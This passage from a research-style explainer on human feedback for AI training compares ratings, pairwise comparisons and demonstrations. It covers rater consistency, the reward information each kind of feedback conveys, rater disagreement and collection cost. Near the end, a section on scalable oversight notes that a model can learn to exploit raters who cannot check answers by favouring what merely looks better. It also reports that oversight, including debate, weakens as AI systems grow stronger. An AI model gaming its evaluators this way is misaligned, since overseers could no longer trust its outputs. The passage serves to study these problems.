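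That result rests on an assumption that favors comparisons. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both kinds of feedback, the advantage disappeared. For a choice between two actions with values from 0 to 1, they proved that ratings need fewer samples than comparisons whenever the variance of the rating noise is at most 4. This covers almost any realistic case, since a variance of 4 means a typical error is twice the width of the scale.

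Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably work well in practice because people's comparisons are less biased and less noisy than their ratings. They did not test this on people, and systems trained on comparisons could have succeeded for other reasons.

*Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020) gives another argument for scores. It proves that certain methods using ratings beat every method that uses only the ranking, even though they assume nothing about how raters use the scale. Badly calibrated scores can therefore still contain useful information beyond their order. But the proof doesn't show whether people order items more accurately when they compare them directly than when they score them.

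### The same translations, scored and compared

Kreutzer and colleagues measured both kinds of consistency in the study that used students' ratings to improve a translation system. They selected 400 pairs of English translations that were similar in length but different in quality according to an automatic measure. Sixteen students scored the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Another 14 saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". To test self-consistency, the researchers showed the second group 100 of the pairs twice and showed the first group the 200 translations from those pairs twice.

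| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23, or 0.28 after standardising | 0.24 |
| Agreement with the rater's own earlier judgment | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| How easy raters found the task (10 = very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Raters agreed with each other about as much when comparing as when scoring. Individual raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The study had only 30 raters, who varied widely, so it could easily have missed a real difference of this size. The agreement figures are only roughly comparable, because one task had five possible answers and the other had three.

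The students who scored translations struggled to weigh one type of error against another, and to judge long sentences with a few serious mistakes. Those who compared translations struggled when two were similar or equally bad.

Removing unreliable raters helped scores more than comparisons. Agreement rose to 0.51 among the eight scorers most consistent with themselves, and to 0.39 among the five most self-consistent comparers. Removing the most disputed items helped comparisons more, raising their agreement to 0.35, against 0.32 for scores. The researchers chose these cut-offs after seeing the data, so new raters would probably agree less.

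Scores also produced better reward models. The researchers compared each model's predictions with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a human-written one. A model trained on standardised scores ranked translations more accurately by this measure than a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons. One reason may be that standardising scores can correct for a strict rater, while comparisons have no similar correction for a rater's habits.

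### Seeing two outputs and choosing between them

Comparing differs from scoring in two ways, since the rater sees a second output and gives a choice instead of a score. Song and colleagues separated these effects using professional translators, eight for Chinese to English and ten for English to German. The same three people judged each translation in three ways, and the researchers measured how much these raters agreed on which translation in a pair was better, or whether the two were equal.

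| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing between two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Choosing between two translations barely improved agreement. Marking errors in translations shown side by side improved it more, though mainly for English to German. This suggests that seeing another translation can matter more than choosing between the two.

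The translators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations together. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same mistake, translators who saw them separately often marked it in one and missed it in the other. They marked the same words in both only 27% of the time, compared with 67% when the translations were side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

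Song and colleagues collected the one-at-a-time marks in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so the translators' extra experience may explain some of the improvement.

Comparing had a clearer advantage over scoring in consistency when experts judged art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 works, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. The specialists scored each work from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings.

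To make the two methods comparable, the researchers converted the scores into "A wins", "B wins" or "tie" for the pairs that the experts had compared. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.37 for direct comparisons and 0.31 for the converted scores. All five experts agreed on 42% of the pairs when comparing and on 29% when scoring.

The experts used the scale very differently, even though they could look at reference paintings for each score. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 81% of cases, compared with 10% for another.

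Zhao and colleagues used the same people for both methods, which makes this a stronger test than one with separate groups. But the experts always scored the paintings first, so familiarity may have helped them when they compared them. A five-grade scale also produces many ties among 50 paintings, which may account for part of the lower agreement.

### Do scores and comparisons favour the same answer?

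Raters could be consistent within each method and still favour different answers depending on the method. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* with answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. People scored answers from 1 to 7 and independently compared pairs of them, with "equal" as an option. They report that the two methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs.

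The full results for 500 pairs show where the disagreement came from.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: A better | Comparison: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| A scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| B scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs and different results for the other 59.4%. In about three-quarters of the pairs with different results, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods gave opposite winners for only 14.2% of all pairs.

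Comparing and scoring both gave a winner for 41.5% of pairs, and they picked the same winner in 66% of those cases. Random choices would have matched about half the time. Over all 500 pairs, agreement corrected for chance was very low, at about 0.11. The 60% figure therefore exaggerates how often the two methods contradict each other, but they still agree poorly.

Some of the mismatch between scores and comparisons is ordinary disagreement between people. Scores and comparisons matched 63% of the time, counting a half match when only one of the two was "equal". In a separate check, counted the same way, one person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time. The figures are not strictly equivalent, because the second involves a majority vote, but they suggest that changing the rater may change the result about as much as changing the method.

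Bansal and colleagues also argue that people attend to different qualities when they score than when they compare. They write in their summary that raters gave denser answers higher scores but favoured accuracy when comparing. In one of their examples, however, the raters who compared preferred the denser answer, while those who scored penalised it. The pairs on which the methods conflicted were closer in quality, so small changes in what raters noticed could have decided the result.

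The method also affected which trained system seemed better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged these answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

When people judged by comparing, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate over unselected answers by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on scores. In both cases, the model trained on the kind of feedback used for judging did better, but the 0.7-point difference under scoring could easily be chance.

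Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 as the judge and with a different way of training the policy. An evaluation that uses only comparisons may therefore overstate the benefit of training on comparisons.

### Ties and forced choices

Two raters who must choose between equally good answers will agree only half the time, however careful they are. They could agree every time if they were allowed to answer "equal". Agreement figures therefore depend on how many close pairs a study includes and whether it allows ties.

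*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that ties are not noise, because people may value two options equally or be unable to rank them. It distinguishes ties from disagreement, such as when one person firmly prefers a plain list of cocktail recipes and another prefers a chattier version. When people are forced to choose, both cases produce a split vote and look the same.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of preference data for pairs of language models, found that people called more ties when the models were closer in overall quality (the correlation between ties and the quality gap was −0.58). Leaving ties out made the differences between models look larger. For the closest pairs, engineers would need thousands of judgments to identify the better model, whether they dropped the ties or counted them as half-votes.

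Allowing ties has its own problem, because people differ in how readily they use them. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, the share of ties ranged from none to 26%, and experts who used more ties tended to agree less with the group. Scoring outputs separately can hide ties. Song and colleagues' translators judged 16% to 19% of pairs equal when comparing them directly, but only about 7% tied when they marked errors in each translation separately. A small error marked in one translation but missed in the other is enough to make their scores differ.

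Weak preferences also seem less stable over time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used stored information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

They preferred the same answer again in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is too small to be confident about this difference, but the researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model. That makes the data cleaner but leaves out the close cases, where feedback may help a reward model most.

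Removing a few careless raters may not solve the problem either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's judgments varied within a theme, relative to random answers. Most people were more consistent than random, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no clear split between reliable and unreliable raters. Any cut-off would therefore be somewhat arbitrary.

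### AI raters

AI raters show some of the same patterns. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 both scored and compared the answers in 42,000 pairs, and the two methods gave the same result for 42% of pairs. Agreement corrected for chance was only about 0.06, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 gave equal scores to 57% of pairs and called 47% equal when comparing, while the figures for people were 41% and 31%. Some of GPT-3.5's ties arose because the researchers recorded a tie whenever reversing the order of the answers changed its verdict.

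*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how often AI raters' judgments change when they rate the same answers repeatedly. For each of 29 tasks, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same pair of answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which scored more than 9 on average.

On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict for that pair. On half of the tasks, the models gave their most common verdict at least 94% of the time, but on about a quarter, more than 20% of verdicts differed from it. It took an average of 11 trials for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

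The average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that asking for a winner can exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. The models may instead have detected real differences that the scores could not show because both answers were already near the top of the scale. Bias can also make a model's choices consistent. On 72% of tasks, GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first.

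Scores vary more than comparisons when engineers change the AI rater or the wording of the instructions. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to score how strongly short texts supported or opposed values such as achievement, on a scale from −10 to 10. The models disagreed about whether the score should be positive or negative for 48% of texts, compared with 29% when scores were calculated from comparisons between texts. The calculated scores also matched the order given by human labels for 84% of pairs of texts, compared with 77% for direct scores. But each calculated score combined several comparisons, so averaging may explain part of the improvement.

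AI raters can also benefit from seeing two outputs together when they give scores. In *MENLO* (2025), language models used a detailed five-point guide to grade how native-like answers were in 47 languages. The models were up to 18 percentage points more accurate at identifying the better of two answers when they graded both together than when they graded each alone. Grading the answers together also worked better than grading each alone with three graded examples for reference. This resembles Song and colleagues' result with human translators, although *MENLO* measured accuracy against human grades instead of agreement between raters.

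### Noise in demonstrations

A mistaken score or comparison puts one wrong label on correctly recorded behaviour, whereas a mistake in a demonstration becomes part of the behaviour that the system learns to copy. If an operator's hand slips while folding a towel, the recording includes the slip, the towel's new position and every movement the operator makes to recover, so one slip can affect hundreds of frames.

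Some of those frames may still be useful, because they show how to recover. A mistaken click has no such benefit.

Agreement is also a poor measure of noise in demonstrations. Two operators who pick up a towel by different corners may both fold it well, so the difference between them is not an error.

Other errors affect every demonstration in the same direction. A stiff joystick can make all operators slower and clumsier than they would be by hand, and recording more demonstrations won't cancel this out. Standardising can correct a strict rater's scores, but there is no similar correction here because nobody recorded how the operators would have moved without the joystick.

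## What can each kind of feedback not convey?

Even feedback without mistakes leaves out some information. The missing information depends on whether people give demonstrations, comparisons or ratings, and collecting more feedback of the same kind often doesn't supply it.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has six squares in a row. Square 1 is an open stairwell, square 6 is a charging point, and a robot starts in square 3. The robot loses 1 point every time step, whether it moves or waits. It gains 10 points for reaching the charger and loses 50 for falling down the stairs, and either one ends the run. The person giving feedback knows all this, and the engineers know all of it except the stairwell's value.

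| Route from square 3 | Total reward | Demonstrated? | Rank in comparisons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the charger | 7 | Yes | 1st | Good |
| One step back, then to the charger | 5 | No | 2nd | Good |
| Wait for three steps | −3 | No | 3rd | Fair |
| Down the stairs | −52 | No | 4th | Bad |

If the engineers assume that the demonstrator chose the best route, they can conclude that the stairwell is worth less than 9 points, because a 9-point prize two steps away would be as good as the charger. They can't conclude that the stairwell is dangerous, because a value of +8 would fit the demonstration equally well. A robot trained on that value would walk into the stairwell from square 2. A demonstration that started in square 2 would lower the limit only to 7 points. To show that the stairwell is harmful, the demonstrator would have to give something up to avoid it, for example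 by taking a longer route.

Comparisons show that the stairs are dangerous, because they rank the stairs below waiting. But they don't show how dangerous, since the order would be the same whether a fall lost the robot 2 points or 5,000. The size of the penalty doesn't matter while the floor is dry. But suppose square 2 is wet, and a robot that tries to leave it has a 10% chance of sliding down the stairs. It can head for the charger or wait three steps for help. If a fall loses 50 points, heading for the charger is worth 0.3 points on average, which is better than waiting. If a fall loses 5,000, heading for the charger is worth about −495, which is much worse than waiting.

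The engineers could measure the danger by showing raters other routes. A careful rater would choose a 40-step wait over a fall, but would choose the fall over a 60-step wait, so the total for the fall is between −60 and −40.

The ratings separate the fall from the safe routes but not the direct route from the detour, because both are rated good. A finer scale would separate those two, but other routes would still share a grade. Ratings also can't show how bad the fall is, because it gets the lowest grade whether its penalty is 50 or 5,000.

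### Rewards that fit the same data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of each kind. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data. If every reward function in a group leads to the same best behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless.

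One harmless ambiguity is potential shaping, which gives every square a number Φ and changes the reward for each step:

new reward = old reward + Φ(next square) − Φ(current square)

(If later rewards count for less, Φ(next square) shrinks by the same factor.) In the corridor, let Φ be 2 in square 4, 4 in square 5 and 0 elsewhere. The robot then earns 2 extra points each for stepping from square 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5, and 4 fewer points on reaching the charger. These changes cancel out, so all four routes keep their totals and the best route stays the same. Scoring or comparing the routes therefore cannot reveal which reward is the true one.

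| Unlimited data of this kind | Rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any that make the same actions best in the squares visited, with few limits elsewhere |
| Demonstrations that follow the noisy-choice model | Those that differ by potential shaping, or that give each action the same average reward when its results are random |
| Noisy comparisons of whole routes from the start | Those that differ by potential shaping |
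| Noisy comparisons of clips that can start anywhere | Only the true one |
| Error-free comparisons of such clips | The true one multiplied by any positive number and, in some environments, others that keep the order |
| The exact total reward of every route from the start | Those that differ by potential shaping |

None of these data reveal the reward for steps that can't happen, and routes from the start also reveal nothing about places the robot can't reach. Skalse and colleagues don't analyse grades, but grades can't reveal more than exact totals do, because anyone who knew a route's exact total could work out its grade.

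In pairwise comparisons, raters who make mistakes can reveal more about how much better one clip is than raters who don't. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the better clip more often when the gap in reward is larger, while a perfect rater picks it every time, however small the gap. Engineers can work out the gap only if the mistakes follow the model's formula exactly and they see many answers for each pair.

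When results are random, demonstrations also can't always distinguish a penalty for a bad outcome from a penalty for the action that risks it. Suppose one step in ten on a wet square ends in a slip. One reward takes off 10 points for each slip, while another takes off 1 point for every step on that square. Both take off 1 point per step on average, so a demonstrator would behave identically under either. If the floor gets wetter and half the steps end in slips, the first takes off 5 points per step on average, while the second still takes off 1. A comparison between a clip with a slip and a clip without one would distinguish these rewards, because the rater sees what happened.

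Skalse and colleagues proved that this ambiguity can make a reward learned from demonstrations almost arbitrarily wrong for any action whose results have changed. They assumed that the reward can depend on where a step ends, as in the slipping example.

Combining two kinds of feedback helps if their ambiguities differ, and Baur and colleagues tested such combinations in simulation. But according to Skalse and colleagues, most kinds have similar ambiguities within one environment, so data from a second environment may help more than a second kind of feedback.

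### A few answers in several places

Engineers never have unlimited data, and the amount they have affects which kind of feedback narrows down the possible rewards most. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a perfect teacher in small grid worlds. Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards after five pieces of feedback, but comparisons left the smallest range when feedback was unlimited.

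On a grid, a demonstration at first narrows down the possible rewards more than a comparison does, because it implies that each chosen action was at least as good as every alternative in that square. A comparison implies only that one route is at least as good as another. But demonstrations show only the best routes, while comparisons can also rank two bad routes or routes that start in different places.

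How much a comparison reveals also depends on which routes are compared. In grids with lava, pairs of randomly chosen routes rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so comparing them revealed little about the main danger.

Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback can leave the reward unclear if it all comes from one layout. Their method first picks the layouts that reveal the most about the reward, then picks feedback within them. With demonstrations, it used four to six layouts on average. The learned rewards produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in ten layouts the teacher had not used, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left larger errors. The teacher was simulated, knew the true reward and never made a mistake, so a human teacher would do worse.

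### Goals and mistakes can look alike

Suppose someone demonstrates the detour in the corridor, stepping back before heading for the charger. The recording is the same whether they started in the wrong direction or want the robot to check square 2 on its way.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They explain behaviour with a reward, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, the process that turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward. Someone who walks to the charger might want to reach it and plan well, might want to fall down the stairs but always do the opposite of what would help, or might want nothing and walk there out of habit.

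Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because each of these explanations can fit everything the person does anywhere. Without other information, whatever the robot does, it can't rule out a reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour could.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any program that explains a person's behaviour can also generate it, and a few extra lines turn the program into the explanation "this person wants to do exactly what they do". That empty explanation is therefore always close to the shortest. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no code, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

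This argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is longer than the empty ones. It would have to include the strength of each human bias, and people disagree about which choices count as biased.

They conclude that engineers must add assumptions about what people want or how they plan, because observation can't supply them. One such assumption, the noisy-choice model, rules out the possibility that a person always does the opposite of what they want. But it gives wrong results for people who repeatedly make the same mistake, because it treats a repeated choice as strong evidence of a preference.

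The argument also applies to comparisons and ratings, because clicking on an answer is behaviour too. But interpreting a click requires a weaker assumption. Engineers have to assume that a person asked to click on the better answer tried to do so and could tell which it was. To interpret a demonstration, they also have to assume that the person could plan and carry out the task well.

### How much better?

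In the corridor, engineers could measure how bad a fall was by comparing it with a long wait. Chatbot raters normally compare two answers to the same question, so they don't compare a medical error in one conversation with a clumsy sentence in another.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons are the wrong kind of data because they don't record how much better one response is than another. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has slightly better style on two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 99.6.

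There is a proof that no training method using only the order of answers can always choose the best available model. For example, two developers might each be choosing between a model that answers a medical question better and one that writes a better poem. They agree about which medical answer and which poem are better, so their comparisons are identical, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. A method that uses only these comparisons has to give both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

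The problem would disappear if one model could give the best answer to every prompt. To check whether training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 prompts during a DPO training run. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts rose.

The proof assumes that people's judgment of each pair is fixed, whereas Bradley-Terry training estimates how much better one response is than another from how often people choose each. Whitfill and Slocum reply that this frequency can't measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula gives both improvements the same size. Datasets also usually contain only one judgment of each pair.

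A single pairwise choice doesn't show how strong the preference is, though a reward model can partly infer this by generalising from similar pairs. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF relies entirely on this generalisation, and they suggest also using response time, because people often choose faster when their preference is strong. Some raters are faster than others, so the method ranks times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those from one rater. In tests with simulated choices and response times, it matched the Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data.

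### Putting a price on an answer

Numeric ratings can show the size of an improvement, but only within a narrow range. On a scale of 1 to 10, the largest possible improvement is nine times the smallest, while the medical correction in the example is worth 500 times as much as a change in style. Whitfill and Slocum add that a 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1 out of 5 in any meaningful sense.

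They instead asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. Five raters provided more than 25,000 of these judgments, on pairs of answers from two collections of chatbot conversations. The researchers propose dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, so that people who name large sums don't dominate. A reward model can then learn from this loss:

loss = average over all pairs of (reward of answer B − reward of answer A − payment to replace A with B)²

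The amounts looked sensible in the published examples. A rater gave a high value, 6.34, to replacing an error code with a full answer about data structures, and a low one, 0.13, to replacing a chatty definition of "nuclear family" with a more formal one.

The researchers then adapted DPO to the payments and called the result CDPO. On pairs kept out of training, CDPO's squared error in predicting payments was 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. The researchers take this as evidence that the payments contain information that comparisons lack. However, the test favours CDPO, because only CDPO had trained on payments. A DPO model that ordered every pair correctly and judged the pairs' relative importance perfectly would still do badly if all its predicted gaps were twice the size of the payments.

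In a more direct test, raters compared and priced answers from two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, CDPO favoured the preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33% (either choice counted as right if the rater had no preference). This is the best evidence for the theory, but the training adjusted only one number, the mix between the two models.

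Another test used an existing reward model in place of the rater to supply exact gaps, and CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. This shows how useful perfect information about preference strength would be, but human payments measure that strength imperfectly.

The last test trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the human payments.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer, with all pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
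| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, for pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where the answer mattered more and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But most of the gains were small, and both models lost to GPT-4 more than 94% of the time.

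The approach also depends on money being a fair measure. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a rater however much they have already spent. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation adjusts for wealth, but it also erases real differences between someone who cares deeply about most answers and someone who hardly cares about any.

Nobody in the study actually paid, so raters could have exaggerated the amounts. Standardisation would remove the exaggeration if it were by the same factor for every amount, but not if raters exaggerated more for worthy subjects, such as medical safety, than for style. Irrelevant details can also influence the amounts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods.

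### When raters want different things

Whitfill and Slocum treat the payments as evidence of one developer's preferences, but most datasets combine the judgments of many people who want different things. A reward model trained without data on who gave each answer has to produce one score for everyone.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. Suppose information about the grants is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%, and other content is worth 0. The information's average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it would be better overall. But it loses 80% of comparisons with other content, so the reward model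 learns to give it a lower score.

They proved that when the training data cover all pairs equally, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

Borda count of an answer = average probability that it beats another answer

This ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's disagreements are spread the same way for every answer. But in general, no method can recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Borda-like averaging may be one reason chatbots give bland answers, since it favours options that few people dislike and can average out what matters to a minority.

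*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, a proof that RLHF respects majority preferences when a single rater judges each pair. But this wouldn't help the low-income students, because the majority doesn't want the information they need.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much average value can be lost this way. They assume that each person follows the noisy-choice model and values every answer between 0 and 1. Suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With beta at 5, people in the minority choose A 99% of the time, and people in the majority still choose it 38% of the time because their values for the two answers differ by only 0.1. A therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other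 answer. The data barely distinguish A from the others, although its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, every method faces cases like this, in which the best policy is better than the one the method produces by a factor of about beta ÷ 2. Nash learning from human feedback does no worse than this limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any rival, rather than fitting a single reward. RLHF and DPO can do about twice as badly when beta is large. If raters mostly compared answers that the starting model seldom gives, RLHF and DPO can do far worse once engineers limit how far the policy may drift from that model. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical chatbot loses.

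Numeric ratings could, in theory, solve the problem. If each person's score equals the answer's value to them, regression recovers the average value, which reflects the strong preferences of the low-income students. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this also gives more influence to people with the most extreme views. People also use rating scales differently, and standardising the scores to correct for this removes some real differences in how much they care.

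Engineers can at least detect the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Their data mixed judgments of which answer was more helpful with judgments of which was less harmful, without labels to distinguish the two. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Using the bottom of each answer's predicted range as its score reduced this to 13%, with only slightly lower accuracy on ordinary questions.

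Response times may also help here. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to estimate the average reward across anonymous raters, assuming that people with stronger preferences decide faster.

Demonstrations have a similar problem. If 20% of demonstrators mention Pell Grants and nothing in the prompt shows the student's income, a chatbot trained to imitate the demonstrators learns to mention the grants about 20% of the time, whether the student is rich or poor.

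### Judging what nobody can do

People can judge a task they can't demonstrate, as long as they can recognise success. Many people can recognise a good song without being able to write one. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody could have demonstrated by moving its joints by hand.

Judging isn't always easier than doing. Anyone who can program can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. In everyday work, judging is usually hard because some faults are hidden. Someone can see a loose fold in a towel, but may not find a security flaw by using a program. A person with no medical training can tell which of two answers about ibuprofen is clearer, but not whether the drug interacts with blood-pressure tablets.

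Unlike a customer, a rater who has to choose between two answers can't refuse both and ask for something easier to check. If the rater can't check either answer, the choice records which one looked better, and a model can learn to exploit that.

### When the AI knows more than its raters

Demonstrations become less useful as an AI system's abilities grow, because copying a weaker performer teaches it to do worse. Comparisons and ratings stay useful for longer, but they also become less useful as outputs get harder to assess. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models write answers that are harder to criticise, although larger models are also better critics.

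That second trend suggests using AI to help the judge. In a debate, for example, an AI critic argues about an answer before a weaker judge assesses it. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also cites a study that modelled this kind of oversight in four games, including debate. In every game, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

Another approach is to split a task into smaller ones that people can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole. If an AI system writes a report on whether its successor is safe, a person may be able to check each experiment but still have to decide how much each one matters to the conclusion. A mistake in that decision could invalidate the whole report.

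People who can't identify the right answer may be able to rule out a wrong one. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can say that the illness has nothing to do with the heart. They show how to evaluate and train AI systems with this kind of feedback.

If four illnesses are equally likely, ruling one out conveys 0.42 bits of information, while naming the right one conveys 2 bits. But three specialists who each ruled out a different illness would together identify the fourth, even if none of them could have diagnosed it. This works only if the right answer is on the list and, for every wrong answer, someone can recognise that it is wrong.

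## What does each kind of feedback cost?

Doing a task usually takes a person longer than judging an attempt at it. The gap is wide for short, simple outputs and much narrower for outputs that are hard to check. The cost of a dataset also depends on the skill and equipment the work requires, how many items the system needs, and whether engineers have to collect them again when the model changes.

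### Writing, comparing and scoring text

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports how long experienced annotators took to do several tasks with summaries of Reddit posts. On average, choosing the better of two summaries took 61.5 seconds, while writing an ideal one took 195.5 seconds, about three times as long. Writing a criticism of a summary took 182.5 seconds, almost as long as writing a new one.

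The ratio was smaller for *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answers questions by searching the web. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. Comparisons probably took that long because judging two researched answers requires careful checking. The work also needed skilled people, and most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree.

Long answers are also slow to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult question. Marking specific passages as well raised this to only 455 seconds, because they had already done the reading. The researchers could turn each disliked passage into an extra training pair, so they got about ten pairs instead of one. Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay questions similarly added only 6 to 10% to the time for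 a comparison.

Spoken explanations take far longer to collect. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took just under a minute to pick a category for how helpful or harmless a response was, and about six minutes in total once they had also explained their reasoning aloud.

Scoring one output involves less material than comparing two, but studies have not always found it faster. White and colleagues' participants rated robot clips faster than they compared them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people were not significantly faster at either task. They took about 10 seconds per rating and often reread the caption to settle on a grade. In *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (2023), raters of longer text estimated that they spent about 40 seconds on each response.

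Quick judgments can take more time in total if engineers need many more of them. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) measured how closely the results from a given amount of annotation time matched those of the full study. Ranking summaries was more efficient than scoring them for judging coherence, but less efficient for judging repetition, at least at first. Most of the summaries avoided repetition, so annotators found them hard to rank.

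Engineers also throw some judgments away. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge each pair of chatbot responses. They excluded 10% of the pairs because the judgments were too far apart and 22% because the average showed no clear winner. That left 7,118 pairs, so each usable pair required roughly four or more judgments on average, including those thrown away.

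### How many judgments does a ranking need?

Rating n outputs once each takes n judgments, but comparing every pair takes n(n − 1) ÷ 2. Ten outputs require 10 ratings or 45 comparisons, and 100 outputs require 100 ratings or 4,950 comparisons.

Engineers rarely need raters to compare every pair. If raters made no mistakes, engineers could build a ranking by adding one output at a time. A rater would compare each new output with the middle output in the ranking, which rules out half the list, then do the same with the remaining half until the new output's place is found. Sorting 100 outputs this way takes at most 573 comparisons, about 12% of the 4,950 possible pairs. Real raters make mistakes, so some comparisons need repeating.

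A reward model needs even fewer comparisons per response, because it can score responses that nobody has compared. Engineers can therefore spend their money on comparing new responses instead of finishing the ranking of old ones.

### What $1,000 buys

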